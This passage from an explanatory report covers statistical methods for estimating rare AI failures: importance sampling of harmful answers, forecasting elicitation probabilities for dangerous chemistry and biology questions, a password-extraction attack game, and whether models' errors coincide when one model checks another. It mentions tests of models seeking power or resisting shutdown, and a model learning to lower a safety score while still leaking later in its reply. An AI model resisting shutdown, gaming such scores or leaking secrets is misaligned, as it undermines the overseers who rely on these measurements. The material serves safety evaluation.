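Suppose that 1% of items contain a table, and that the model fails on 10% of these and on 0.01% of the others. The true failure rate is about 0.11%, so 1,000 ordinary runs would produce about one failure. Now suppose the analyst instead gives each run an even chance of using an item with a table. Items with a table then have a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the others 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. In 1,000 runs, the analyst would see about 50 failures on items with a table and most likely none on the others. The unweighted failure rate would be 5%, but the weighted estimate would be 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%, close to the true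 rate.

The standard error of this method is 0.046 percentage points, compared with 0.105 for ordinary sampling, so the 1,000 runs give about the same precision as 5,000 ordinary ones.

Items without a table have large weights, so a single failure among them adds 1.98/1,000, or about 0.2 percentage points, and triples the estimate. This happens in only about 5% of tests. In the other 95%, the analyst sees about 50 failures with small, equal weights and calculates a standard error of about 0.014 points. That is less than a third of the true standard error, because the sample has missed the failures that cause most of the uncertainty.

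A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each failure. With 50 failures of weight 0.02 and one of weight 1.98, it is about 2, so the 51 failures carry little more information than two equally weighted ones. But this check can't detect large weights that haven't appeared in the sample. *Defensive sampling* prevents extreme weights by drawing a fixed share λ of the runs from the original population, so that no weight can exceed 1/λ, which is 10 when λ is 10%.

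### Importance sampling on language models

Kim and colleagues used importance sampling to choose among the roughly 100,000 variants of each word problem. They began by drawing all names and numbers equally often, then made those that appeared in failures more likely, and repeated this ten times. This is the *cross-entropy method*, which gradually moves Q towards the inputs that cause failures. They then mixed in 10%, 30% or 50% of ordinary sampling to limit the weights.

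The savings ranged from almost nothing to a factor of 156. The largest was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem where 81% of its failures involved the number 35. The method saved almost nothing on another problem, where the same model failed more often and less predictably. Taking a majority vote over more answers usually increased the savings, because it removed random slips and left the systematic errors. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the fish problem, the savings rose from a factor of 3.7 with 4 answers to 16.4 with 16. These figures come from the best settings Kim and colleagues tried, so someone who had to fix the settings in advance might save less.

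Angell and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and oversampled harmful answers. They altered the model's internal activations to make it more willing to comply, collected answers from the altered version, and weighted each one by

P(answer under the original model) / Q(answer under the altered model)

A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each word or word fragment. Small differences between the original and altered models therefore multiply, and a long answer can have an enormous or tiny weight. One remedy was to let the altered model write only the beginning of an answer and the original model finish it. The probabilities for the rest then cancel out, so only the beginning affects the weight. Another remedy was to blend the two models. A tenth of the requests were used to choose the settings.

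The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The evidence is weaker for lower probabilities. Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison any request that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary samples, which happens about 37% of the time when the elicitation probability is one in 10,000. They report some probabilities as low as 5 in a trillion, which ordinary sampling could not confirm. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

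Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrowed a method from physics that does not need an altered model. They studied TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and asked how often it produces text that is very hard to read. Their program starts with a story, cuts it at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours less readable text. In the long run, a story x with difficulty score φ(x) appears with a probability proportional to

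P(x) × e^(−λφ(x))

In this formula, λ sets the strength and direction of the bias, and negative values favour difficult text. Dorman and colleagues ran the procedure at several bias strengths and combined the results with 200,000 ordinary stories, a technique called *umbrella sampling*. The combined sample covers the whole range from typical to extremely rare text.

The plain-language summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* states that 8 million generations were enough to study text that the model would produce about once in a hundred trillion attempts. With the same amount of computing, ordinary sampling produced about 4 million stories, hardly any of them in the extreme range. Many of the hardest texts were long repetitions of a syllable such as "ru", though the model still gave these a fairly high probability.

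The estimates for the rarest texts are rough. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their runs, some of these estimates changed by nearly 100%, so they are probably reliable only to an order of magnitude. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the rare event. Readability is one, but many harmful acts either happen or do not, so researchers would first have to find a measure that rises as the model gets closer to committing them.

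## Forecasting failures rarer than any in the test

Oversampling works only if the analyst knows how to make failures more common. A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts without a failure, and expects 100,000 or more prompts after release, may not know how. Jones and colleagues proposed forecasting such failures by measuring how close the model comes to failing on each test prompt and extrapolating from the closest cases.

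### From near misses to a forecast

A single run either fails or doesn't, but a prompt's elicitation probability, p, can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. As a harmless example, suppose that a cooking assistant occasionally answers in rhyme, and that the developer has 999 prompts drawn at random from real use. The forecast takes five steps:

1. **Estimate p for each prompt.** The developer can run the prompt many times and count the rhymes, or use importance sampling to save runs. If the behaviour is one fixed sentence, its probability follows directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word.
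2. **Turn p into a score,** ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score.
3. **Estimate how rare each score is.** The *survival probability* S of a score is the share of all possible prompts that would score higher. For the i-th highest of M scores, a standard estimate is i/(M + 1), so the highest of the 999 gets 1/1,000 and the tenth highest gets 10/1,000.
4. **Fit a straight line** to the ten highest scores: log S = aψ + b.
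5. **Extend the line.** Among n deployment prompts, the highest score should be near the one that a share 1/n of prompts exceed, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Converting back gives p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose that the highest p is 1%, the tenth highest is 0.1%, and the other eight lie on the line between them. The two scores are −1.53 and −1.93, which gives a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −15.6. In this example, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log p by two thirds:

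| Number of prompts | Forecast p of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

If the developer had run each of the ten worst prompts only once, the chance of seeing no rhymes would have been 97%.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log S is nearly a straight line at the top end. Jones and colleagues expect this type by analogy, without a proof, because a language model's prediction error falls along a similar curve as training continues, and trying more prompts is also a kind of optimisation.

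The same line also gives a forecast of the chance of at least one failure when each prompt runs once. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the developer should expect about ten failures.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each question, and measured p for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For comparison, they tried a *log-normal method*, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

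The average error in log₁₀ p was 1.7 for the straight line, a factor of about 50, and 2.4 for the log-normal method, a factor of about 250. The straight line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal method's were too low 72% of the time. A developer who relies on a forecast that is too low could release an unsafe model.

The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a geometric mean factor of at least 2,500. The straight-line method's average error fell from about 2.0 with 100 evaluation prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal method hardly improved.

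For most of these tests, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. Angell and colleagues criticise this as a handcrafted stand-in for harm, because the same information in different words would not count. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per prompt and looking for a telling keyword. The average error was 0.17, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that deployment would contain nothing worse than the evaluation set gave an error of 0.47, a factor of 3. But these deployments had at most 10,000 prompts.

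The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. Its average error was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. In these tests, the researchers varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

In all of these tests, the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same source, and the deployment was at most about a thousand times larger. Real deployments can be millions of times larger than the test, and users who want to misuse a model will change their prompts when the first ones fail. Angell and colleagues also forecast risk on unseen prompts, but they used 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrases to forecast risk on the remaining 70%, which required little extrapolation.

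### Where the error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically why these forecasts go wrong. One source of error is noise, because the ten highest scores in a random sample depend partly on luck. A small change in the slope of the line then causes a large change in forecasts far beyond the data.

Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the size of this noise for a forecast from 44 prompts to 891, assuming that the true tail is perfectly straight. The typical error is as large as the error from misjudging the number of deployment prompts by a factor of 25. Even the best possible rule of this kind, using the same ten scores, would be off by a factor of about ten. Part of the error comes from chance in which prompts turn up in deployment, and no forecast can remove that part.

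The forecasts also tend to be too high, because the i/(M + 1) estimate makes the top scores seem less rare than they typically are on a logarithmic scale. If the deployment is 100 times larger than the test, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. Jones and colleagues similarly remarked that their forecasts were slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. Changing the estimate of rarity can remove this bias but not the noise.

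A second source of error is curvature. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line beyond the test, and too low if they rise faster. Ten points can hardly reveal this, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over the short range they cover. In the cooking example, they run from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000, a factor of ten, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts extends the line by another factor of 100.

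Suppose the assistant's scores actually follow a bell curve that passes through the same first and tenth points. If the ten highest scores fall exactly where that curve predicts, a straight line explains 99.9% of their variation. But extending that line gives a p of 13% for the worst of 100,000 prompts, when the true value is about 8.5%. Real scores are noisier, so the curvature would be harder to see.

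The most dangerous error occurs when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. Suppose that one cooking question in 20,000 is written in rhyme, and that the assistant answers these in rhyme 90% of the time. About five of them would appear in 100,000 deployment prompts, but the 999 test prompts have a 95% chance of containing none. If they contain none, the ten points and the line would be the same as before, and the forecast would still be 13%. A better formula could not fix this, because the test scores would contain no information about the rhyming questions.

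### Forecasts on toxic user prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts from real users, taking 85,601 labelled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They defined p as the probability that a reply begins with a word from a list of offensive words, and tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

The forecast was too low for all eleven models. With 44 test prompts, the median forecast was 5 to 246 times too low, depending on the model, at the deployment size where that model's forecast did worst. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

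These figures are hard to compare with the 34% rate of low forecasts that Jones and colleagues found. Schwarzer and Niekum picked the worst deployment size for each model and used only 44 prompts, less than half the number in the earlier study's smallest evaluation set.

The forecasts can also be too high on real prompts. In a separate analysis of a similar score, with deployments ten times larger than the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that some scores approach a ceiling that the line doesn't account for, though their checks were inconclusive. A developer therefore can't just reuse a safety margin from another study.

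### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the straight line fits it better. They repeatedly split a large set of training prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the failure probabilities of the worst prompts in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. The adjustments have to be restricted, because in an early version without restrictions the forecasts improved but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

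The main experiment used a game in which a small language model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract the password, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment set of 891 prompts usually had at least one. The training method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, or nearly 8 for the error itself. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

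The results on real prompts are more modest. In the first training runs on toxic WildChat prompts, the models' replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum do not count the improved forecasts as evidence. A gentler version of the training left the model able to answer ordinary prompts and reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in the error itself. The forecast improved on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

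The method assumes that the developer already has a training set that is about as large as the deployment and includes the rare kinds of prompt. The new passwords faced the same kinds of attack as the training passwords, so the experiment does not show that training helps against an attack nobody anticipated.

Training can also lower the score without making the model safer. The score covered only the first word of a reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training, including 170 where it leaked only after the first word, and in none after training.

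### Checking a forecast

Noise in the estimates of p can create a false tail, so the forecaster should check them first. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have a p of exactly 0.2% and the developer runs each one 100 times. About 17 prompts will fail at least twice by chance, so each of the ten highest estimates will be 2% or more, at least ten times the true value. Rerunning the top prompts would expose this. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that more precise estimates for individual prompts could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

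A developer with 20,000 scored prompts can make a forecast from a random 1,000, compare it with the worst of the other 19,000, and repeat this with many random splits. The spread of the errors is a more reliable guide to the uncertainty than how well the line fits. However, this only tests a 19-fold extrapolation, and it can't account for kinds of prompt missing from all 20,000.

It also helps to refit the line with the top 5, 20 or 50 scores, or with a more flexible formula for the tail. Using more points makes the forecast less noisy if the tail is straight but worse if it is curved, so a forecast that keeps changing as points are added is a warning sign of a curved tail. Agreement among the fits is only mildly reassuring, because they all use the same prompts.

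To find kinds of prompt missing from the test, the forecaster can read the highest-scoring prompts, ask what they have in common, and write or collect others that might have the same effect. This search doesn't give a failure rate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method, RARETRAP, that maps the prompts that cause severe failures and estimates their probability under a stated distribution of prompts. The estimate is relevant to real use only to the extent that this distribution resembles the prompts people actually send.

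Traffic can also change after the test. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. A forecaster can compare the scores of old and recent prompts where both have data, but has to assume how they differ further out in the tail.

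The strongest check is to fix the forecast before release and compare it with what happens. Williams and colleagues came close with GPT-5.4, fixing their final forecasts after the release but before seeing the outcomes. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier models analysed in hindsight, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. But those failures were common enough to count. If a developer forecasts that one run in ten million will fail, it would need three million runs without a failure, and a grader that misses very few failures, just to rule out a rate ten times higher.

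## Comparing models on their wrong answers alone

Comparing two models only on their wrong answers judges each model on a different set of items, selected by its own errors. As a model becomes more accurate, its set gets smaller and contains different kinds of items. Analysts might compare models this way to see whether a newer model's mistakes are stranger, or whether two models make the same ones, because the correct answers seem to contain no information about mistakes.

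### How a constant trait can seem to grow

Suppose four models take the same 1,000-item test, and each misreads a double negative on five items. The models differ only in how often they fail because they don't know the answer.

| Accuracy | Failures from lack of knowledge | Failures from misreading | Misreading as a share of failures | Misreading as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 295 | 5 | 2% | 0.5% |
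| 95% | 45 | 5 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 99.4% | 1 | 5 | 83% | 0.5% |

All four models misread double negatives equally often, but the more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. Double negatives therefore account for a larger share of their failures, and someone who read only the failures might wrongly conclude that the problem grows with capability.

Statisticians call this *collider bias*. A collider is an event with two or more possible causes, such as a failure that can come from ignorance or from misreading. Even if the causes are unrelated, they become correlated when we look only at cases where the event happened. If a model knows nearly everything, few of its failures can come from ignorance, so most must have another cause. Similarly, fires have nothing to do with burnt toast, but if a smoke alarm goes off and nobody has made toast, a fire is much more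 likely.

The 83% figure is correct, and a developer deciding what to fix next in the best model should probably start with double negatives. But to find out whether better models misread more often, the analyst needs the misreading rate over all items, or over a set fixed in advance, such as every item with a double negative.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a way to compare two models' mistakes that keeps the correct answers in the calculation. *Error consistency* is the agreement between two models on which items they get right and wrong, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It applies Cohen's kappa, a much older measure of agreement between raters, to right and wrong answers:

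κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement assumes that their errors are unrelated. If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂, it is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

A κ of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same items, and a κ of 0 means they agree only as often as chance would predict.

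Suppose two models each make 10 errors on 1,000 items. The expected agreement is 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. If they share one error, they disagree on the other 18 items that either gets wrong, so the observed agreement is 0.982 and

κ = (0.982 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.09

With two shared errors, κ is about 0.19, and with none it is about −0.01. For two equally accurate models that rarely fail, κ is roughly the share of each model's errors that the other also makes.

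If the errors were scattered at random, the models would share at least one about 10% of the time, and two or more only about 0.4% of the time. Two shared errors are therefore good evidence that the errors are not scattered at random, but the reason may simply be that the same items are hard for both models. If all the errors of both models fell at random among the same 100 hard items, the models would share one error on average, so shared difficulty alone could explain a κ of 0.09.

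A low κ can also be misleading. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on each of those 100 items and never fails elsewhere. If it takes the test twice, it will make about ten errors each time, but only about one will be the same. Its κ with itself is then about 0.09, and we would hardly expect a different model to agree with it more closely. The possible agreement depends on the model's error-incoherence, the share of its total error that comes from variation between runs. Running each model twice is therefore useful, because its agreement with itself provides a baseline for judging its agreement with other models.

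Kappa (κ) can't measure how similar two models' errors are if either model has none. If both models are perfect, the expected agreement is 1 and the formula divides by zero. If only one is perfect, the observed and expected agreement both equal the other model's accuracy, so κ is 0. Because one model has no errors, this 0 is not evidence that the models' errors are unrelated.

Unequal accuracy also limits κ. If one model makes 10 errors and the other makes 100, κ cannot exceed about 0.17, even if the weaker model repeats all of the stronger model's errors.

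Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to test whether image-recognition networks see as people do. The networks agreed with one another on which images were hard more than people agreed among themselves, but they agreed with people only slightly more than expected by chance. A high κ between networks and people would not have proved that they use the same method, because different methods can fail on the same items.

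### Error bars on error consistency

Researchers often published error consistency (κ) values without error bars. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) used the bootstrap to add them in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They also simulated pairs of equally accurate classifiers with a true κ of 0.5. Even with 400 trials, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines that an influential 2021 study reported.

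Klein and colleagues then reanalysed that study, in which 52 vision models and a few people sorted distorted images into 16 categories. They still found that people agree with one another more than models agree with people, which was the study's main conclusion. But the differences between models were mostly too small to be reliable, and every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks vision models by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten models by error consistency could have been the second best. The intervals for Brain-Score are approximate because it does not store the models' individual answers.

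When accuracy is close to perfect and the test is small, the resampled values of κ also tend to be too low, because some resamples contain no errors by one of the models. In those resamples, κ is 0 no matter how similar the models are.

With ten errors per model, this rarely happens, but the interval is still very wide. If the two models in the example share one error, 37% of bootstrap resamples leave it out. The 95% percentile interval for κ runs from about −0.01 to 0.30, which ranges from models with unrelated errors to models that share nearly a third of their errors.

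Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75%, or 90% at most. A model that is right 99% of the time is far above that limit. The analyst could switch to harder items, but two models that fail on the same hard items do not necessarily make the same rare mistakes on easy ones.

### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each model gives. If one model gives Sydney as Australia's capital and another gives Melbourne, they count as agreeing because both are wrong.

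In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with results for 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%. Picking among the three wrong options at random would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

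More accurate models agreed on a larger share of their joint errors. The study's regression for Helm predicts agreement on about 60% of joint errors for two models of average accuracy, and about 74% for two models one standard deviation above average. Having the same developer added only about two percentage points. A Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of their joint errors, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public information connecting the two.

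These comparisons include only questions that both models get wrong. Two weak models will both fail many ordinary questions, while the smaller set that two strong models both fail may consist mainly of questions that are unusual in some way. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for some questions being harder, or for some wrong options being close enough to correct to attract accurate models.

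Goel and colleagues developed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which distinguishes between different wrong answers and adjusts for accuracy. It has the same form as κ, but the observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own stated probabilities. For questions with K options, the expected agreement is

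m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (K − 1)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. If only the chosen answers are available, each counts as having a probability of 1.

For the two models that share one error in 1,000 four-option items, CAPA is about 0.09 if they choose the same wrong option on that item and 0.04 if they choose different ones. Error consistency is 0.09 in both cases.

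Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Average CAPA rose with accuracy. They also found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty explains little of the trend.

However, the formula assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that the wrong answers of different models coincide up to 3.2 times as often as this assumption implies. They estimate the chance level separately for each question from the wrong answers of other models. This accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others. But if every model has the same blind spot, the shared mistake becomes part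 of the chance level, and the measure no longer counts it as unusual.

### Could faulty questions explain the agreement?

Another explanation for the rise in agreement is that the joint errors of accurate models come mostly from wrong answer keys and tempting options. Wrong keys make accurate models "fail" on the same items and with the same answer.

Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option items, 20 of them marked with the wrong answer in the key. Two equally accurate models fail independently and choose among the incorrect options at random, so their real errors are unrelated.

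| Real failure rate | Items on which both are marked wrong | Same answer when both are marked wrong | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 172 | 35% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 28 | 68% | 0.14 |
| 1% | 20 | 98% | 0.66 |

If all the answer keys were correct, agreement would be 33% in every row and error consistency would average zero. The 20 wrong keys alone make the models' mistakes appear to converge as the models improve. A plausible wrong option can have the same effect if strong and weak models choose it equally often.

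The example shows that faulty questions could produce the observed trend. Whether they do is a hypothesis, and the evidence so far is mixed.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested part of it on rough numerical estimates by 15 small models, which tended to go wrong on the same questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%, so label errors were not the main source of error. However, small models make many real errors, and in the example, mistakes in the key have little effect when real errors are common.

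Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied more accurate models. They asked three leading models from different companies to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among six such models, adjusting for how hard each item was for a group of weaker models barely changed the average correlation, from 0.465 to 0.467. This is evidence that ordinary difficulty does not explain the correlation, although the weaker models measured difficulty crudely because they were only about 63% accurate.

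Hossain and colleagues also reversed up to 10% of the labels at random, which raised the correlation among the weaker models only from 0.21 to 0.23. They don't report the same test for the accurate models, where label errors would matter more. If 5% of the labels were wrong, judges with 92% measured accuracy would have an error correlation of about 0.56 even if their real errors were unrelated. They don't identify the cause of the correlation.

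Some of these tests have enough faulty labels to matter. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that a re-annotation flagged 6.25% of 5,984 questions from MMLU, the source of the Helm questions. If that share holds for the whole test, flagged questions could account for up to two fifths of the recorded errors of a model with 85% accuracy.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) looked for suspicious labels in a test of 1,500 questions about images. On 8.9% of them, every usable answer from its three models was the same and contradicted the key. Previous human checks found label errors at a similar rate, but the study did not check these questions by hand, so the models could share a real mistake on some of them.

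There is less evidence about tempting options. *ADAGE* (2026) tested 14 models on proverbs and measured the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular wrong option. In Amharic, where the models did little better than guess, this share was above 0.50, compared with the 0.33 that the study gives for an even spread. But even when models choose at random, the most popular of three wrong options usually gets more than a third of the choices. With ten models, its share would average 0.49, so a figure slightly above 0.50 is weak evidence that models tend to choose the same wrong option.

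The most direct check is to read the joint errors. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and on none of 530 maths problems. In one of the six cases, the models' answer differed from the answer key only in its units, because they gave energy per mole and the key used energy per gram. In another, all four models made the same wrong assumption about acceleration and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Joint errors can therefore be either unit mismatches or real shared mistakes, but six cases can't show which is more common.

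In a stronger test, experts who haven't seen the models' answers would check every item that highly accurate models jointly miss. The analyst would then correct the answer keys, rescore all the models and see whether agreement still rises with accuracy.

### Choosing the denominator

Even with perfect answer keys, the rate of agreement depends on which items we count in the denominator. Suppose the accurate pair of models from before share two of their ten errors and give the same wrong answer on one of those two. A weaker pair make 300 errors each, share 100, and give the same wrong answer on 40 of those.

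| Divide by | Question | Accurate pair | Weaker pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items both get wrong | When both fail, how often do they give the same wrong answer? | 1 of 2 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Items at least one gets wrong | When either fails, how often do both make the same mistake? | 1 of 18 (6%) | 40 of 500 (8%) |
| All items | How often do they make the same mistake? | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
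| Items on which they give the same answer | How often is their shared answer wrong? | 1 of 983 (0.1%) | 40 of 540 (7%) |

The accurate pair look more alike when we divide by the number of items both models get wrong, but they make the same mistake 40 times less often across all items. The 50% also comes from only two items, so its exact 95% interval runs from about 1% to 99%.

"Both wrong" is the right denominator for studying whether models have the same misconceptions. It doesn't show how well one model can check another, because it leaves out every mistake that only one of them makes. Tieman and Markou therefore use "at least one wrong", and show that the resulting rate is the product of two others:

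same wrong answer, given at least one wrong = (both wrong, given at least one wrong) × (same wrong answer, given both wrong)

For the accurate pair, this is 2/18 × 1/2 = 1/18. The two factors respond differently to accuracy. If errors are independent and the failure rates are f₁ and f₂, the first factor is

f₁f₂ / (f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂)

If two models make errors independently, the share of questions both get wrong, among those at least one gets wrong, is about 0.5% when each model fails 1% of the time and about 18% when each fails 30% of the time. This share therefore tends to fall as models improve, even if their errors become no more independent, so it needs a correction for chance.

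A developer who lets two models check each other's work mainly wants to know how many mistakes will get past both. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it *false agreement* when two models accept the same false claim. They divide by all the false claims, since those are the only ones on which this error can happen. If the models wrongly accept shares f₁ and f₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

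false agreement = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁) f₂(1 − f₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. For models with equal error rates, ρ equals error consistency.

If two models each have an error rate of 1% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will accept the same 5 or so of every 1,000 false claims. With error rates of 30% and a correlation of 0.1, that number rises to about 111. More accurate models can therefore have more correlated errors and still fail together less often. But a developer who assumed that the accurate pair's errors were independent would expect both models to accept only 0.1 false claims in 1,000, and would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 50.

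Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using both the models' answers and *probes*, simple classifiers that label a claim based on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate checker may therefore help more than choosing one from a different family.

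A user who sees two models agree also needs to know what share of jointly accepted claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found that this share could reach 37% for the models' answers. It also depends on how many of the claims are false to begin with, so it would be lower where most claims are true.

They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key, by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as 61 < 72 with 61 > 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum for false agreement. Errors in the answer key cannot inflate this count, but it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

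A study of shared errors should publish five counts for each pair of models: items both get right, items only the first gets wrong, items only the second gets wrong, items both get wrong with the same answer, and items both get wrong with different answers. Readers can then calculate error consistency and all the rates in the table.

Tieman and Markou measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, and they required at least 30 questions that both models had failed. Two models that fail together on one question in 1,000 would have to answer about 30,000 questions to reach that minimum.

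## The dispute over whether capable models' errors are consistent or random

Two models' errors can match only about as closely as each model's own errors match across repeated runs of the same items. Hägele and colleagues used such runs to study how very capable AI will fail. They concluded that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer, and that making models larger does not reliably prevent this. Critics have objected to both the statistics and the conclusions about alignment.

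### The hot mess hypothesis

Before the experiments, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that more intelligent things generally behave less coherently. He observed that people are a "hot mess" of contradictory behaviour, while most work on the risks of misaligned AI assumes that a very intelligent system would be coherent. He tested his suspicion with a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions, five others ranked the list by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single set of goals explains the behaviour. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

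The survey recorded only the opinions of eleven people. Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, wanted to measure the same thing in AI models. They treated consistent errors as a sign that a model has the wrong goal, and varying errors as a sign that it is a hot mess.

### Splitting the error into bias and variance

Coding tasks give the simplest version of the measure. Suppose that a model attempts a task many times and that its code passes one particular automatic check in a share y of the runs. If a failed check counts as an error of 1 and a passed one as 0, the average error is 1 − y, which splits into two parts:

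1 − y = (1 − y)² + y(1 − y)

The first part, the squared *bias*, measures how far the average outcome is from a perfect one. The second, the *variance*, measures how much the runs differ from their average. The error is all bias if the check fails every time, and half bias and half variance if it passes half the time.

Error-incoherence, the variance's share of the total error, is therefore

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

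The sums cover all test items. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time. For pass-or-fail outcomes, error-incoherence is also the probability that a randomly chosen failure would disappear if the model ran the same item again, so it is 0.5 if half of the failures recur on a rerun.

In machine learning, "variance" usually refers to how much a model's predictions would change if researchers trained it again. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed, so the variation came from randomness in the model's word choice and, on the knowledge tests, from changing the worked examples in the prompt.

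For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the measure uses logarithms. A run's error is −ln of the probability it gives to the correct option. The bias is the error of an average answer, which the researchers compute by taking the geometric mean of the runs' probabilities for each option and rescaling the means to add up to 1. The variance is the rest of the error. They also calculated a version with squared differences, known as the Brier score, and found similar patterns.

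### The models and tests

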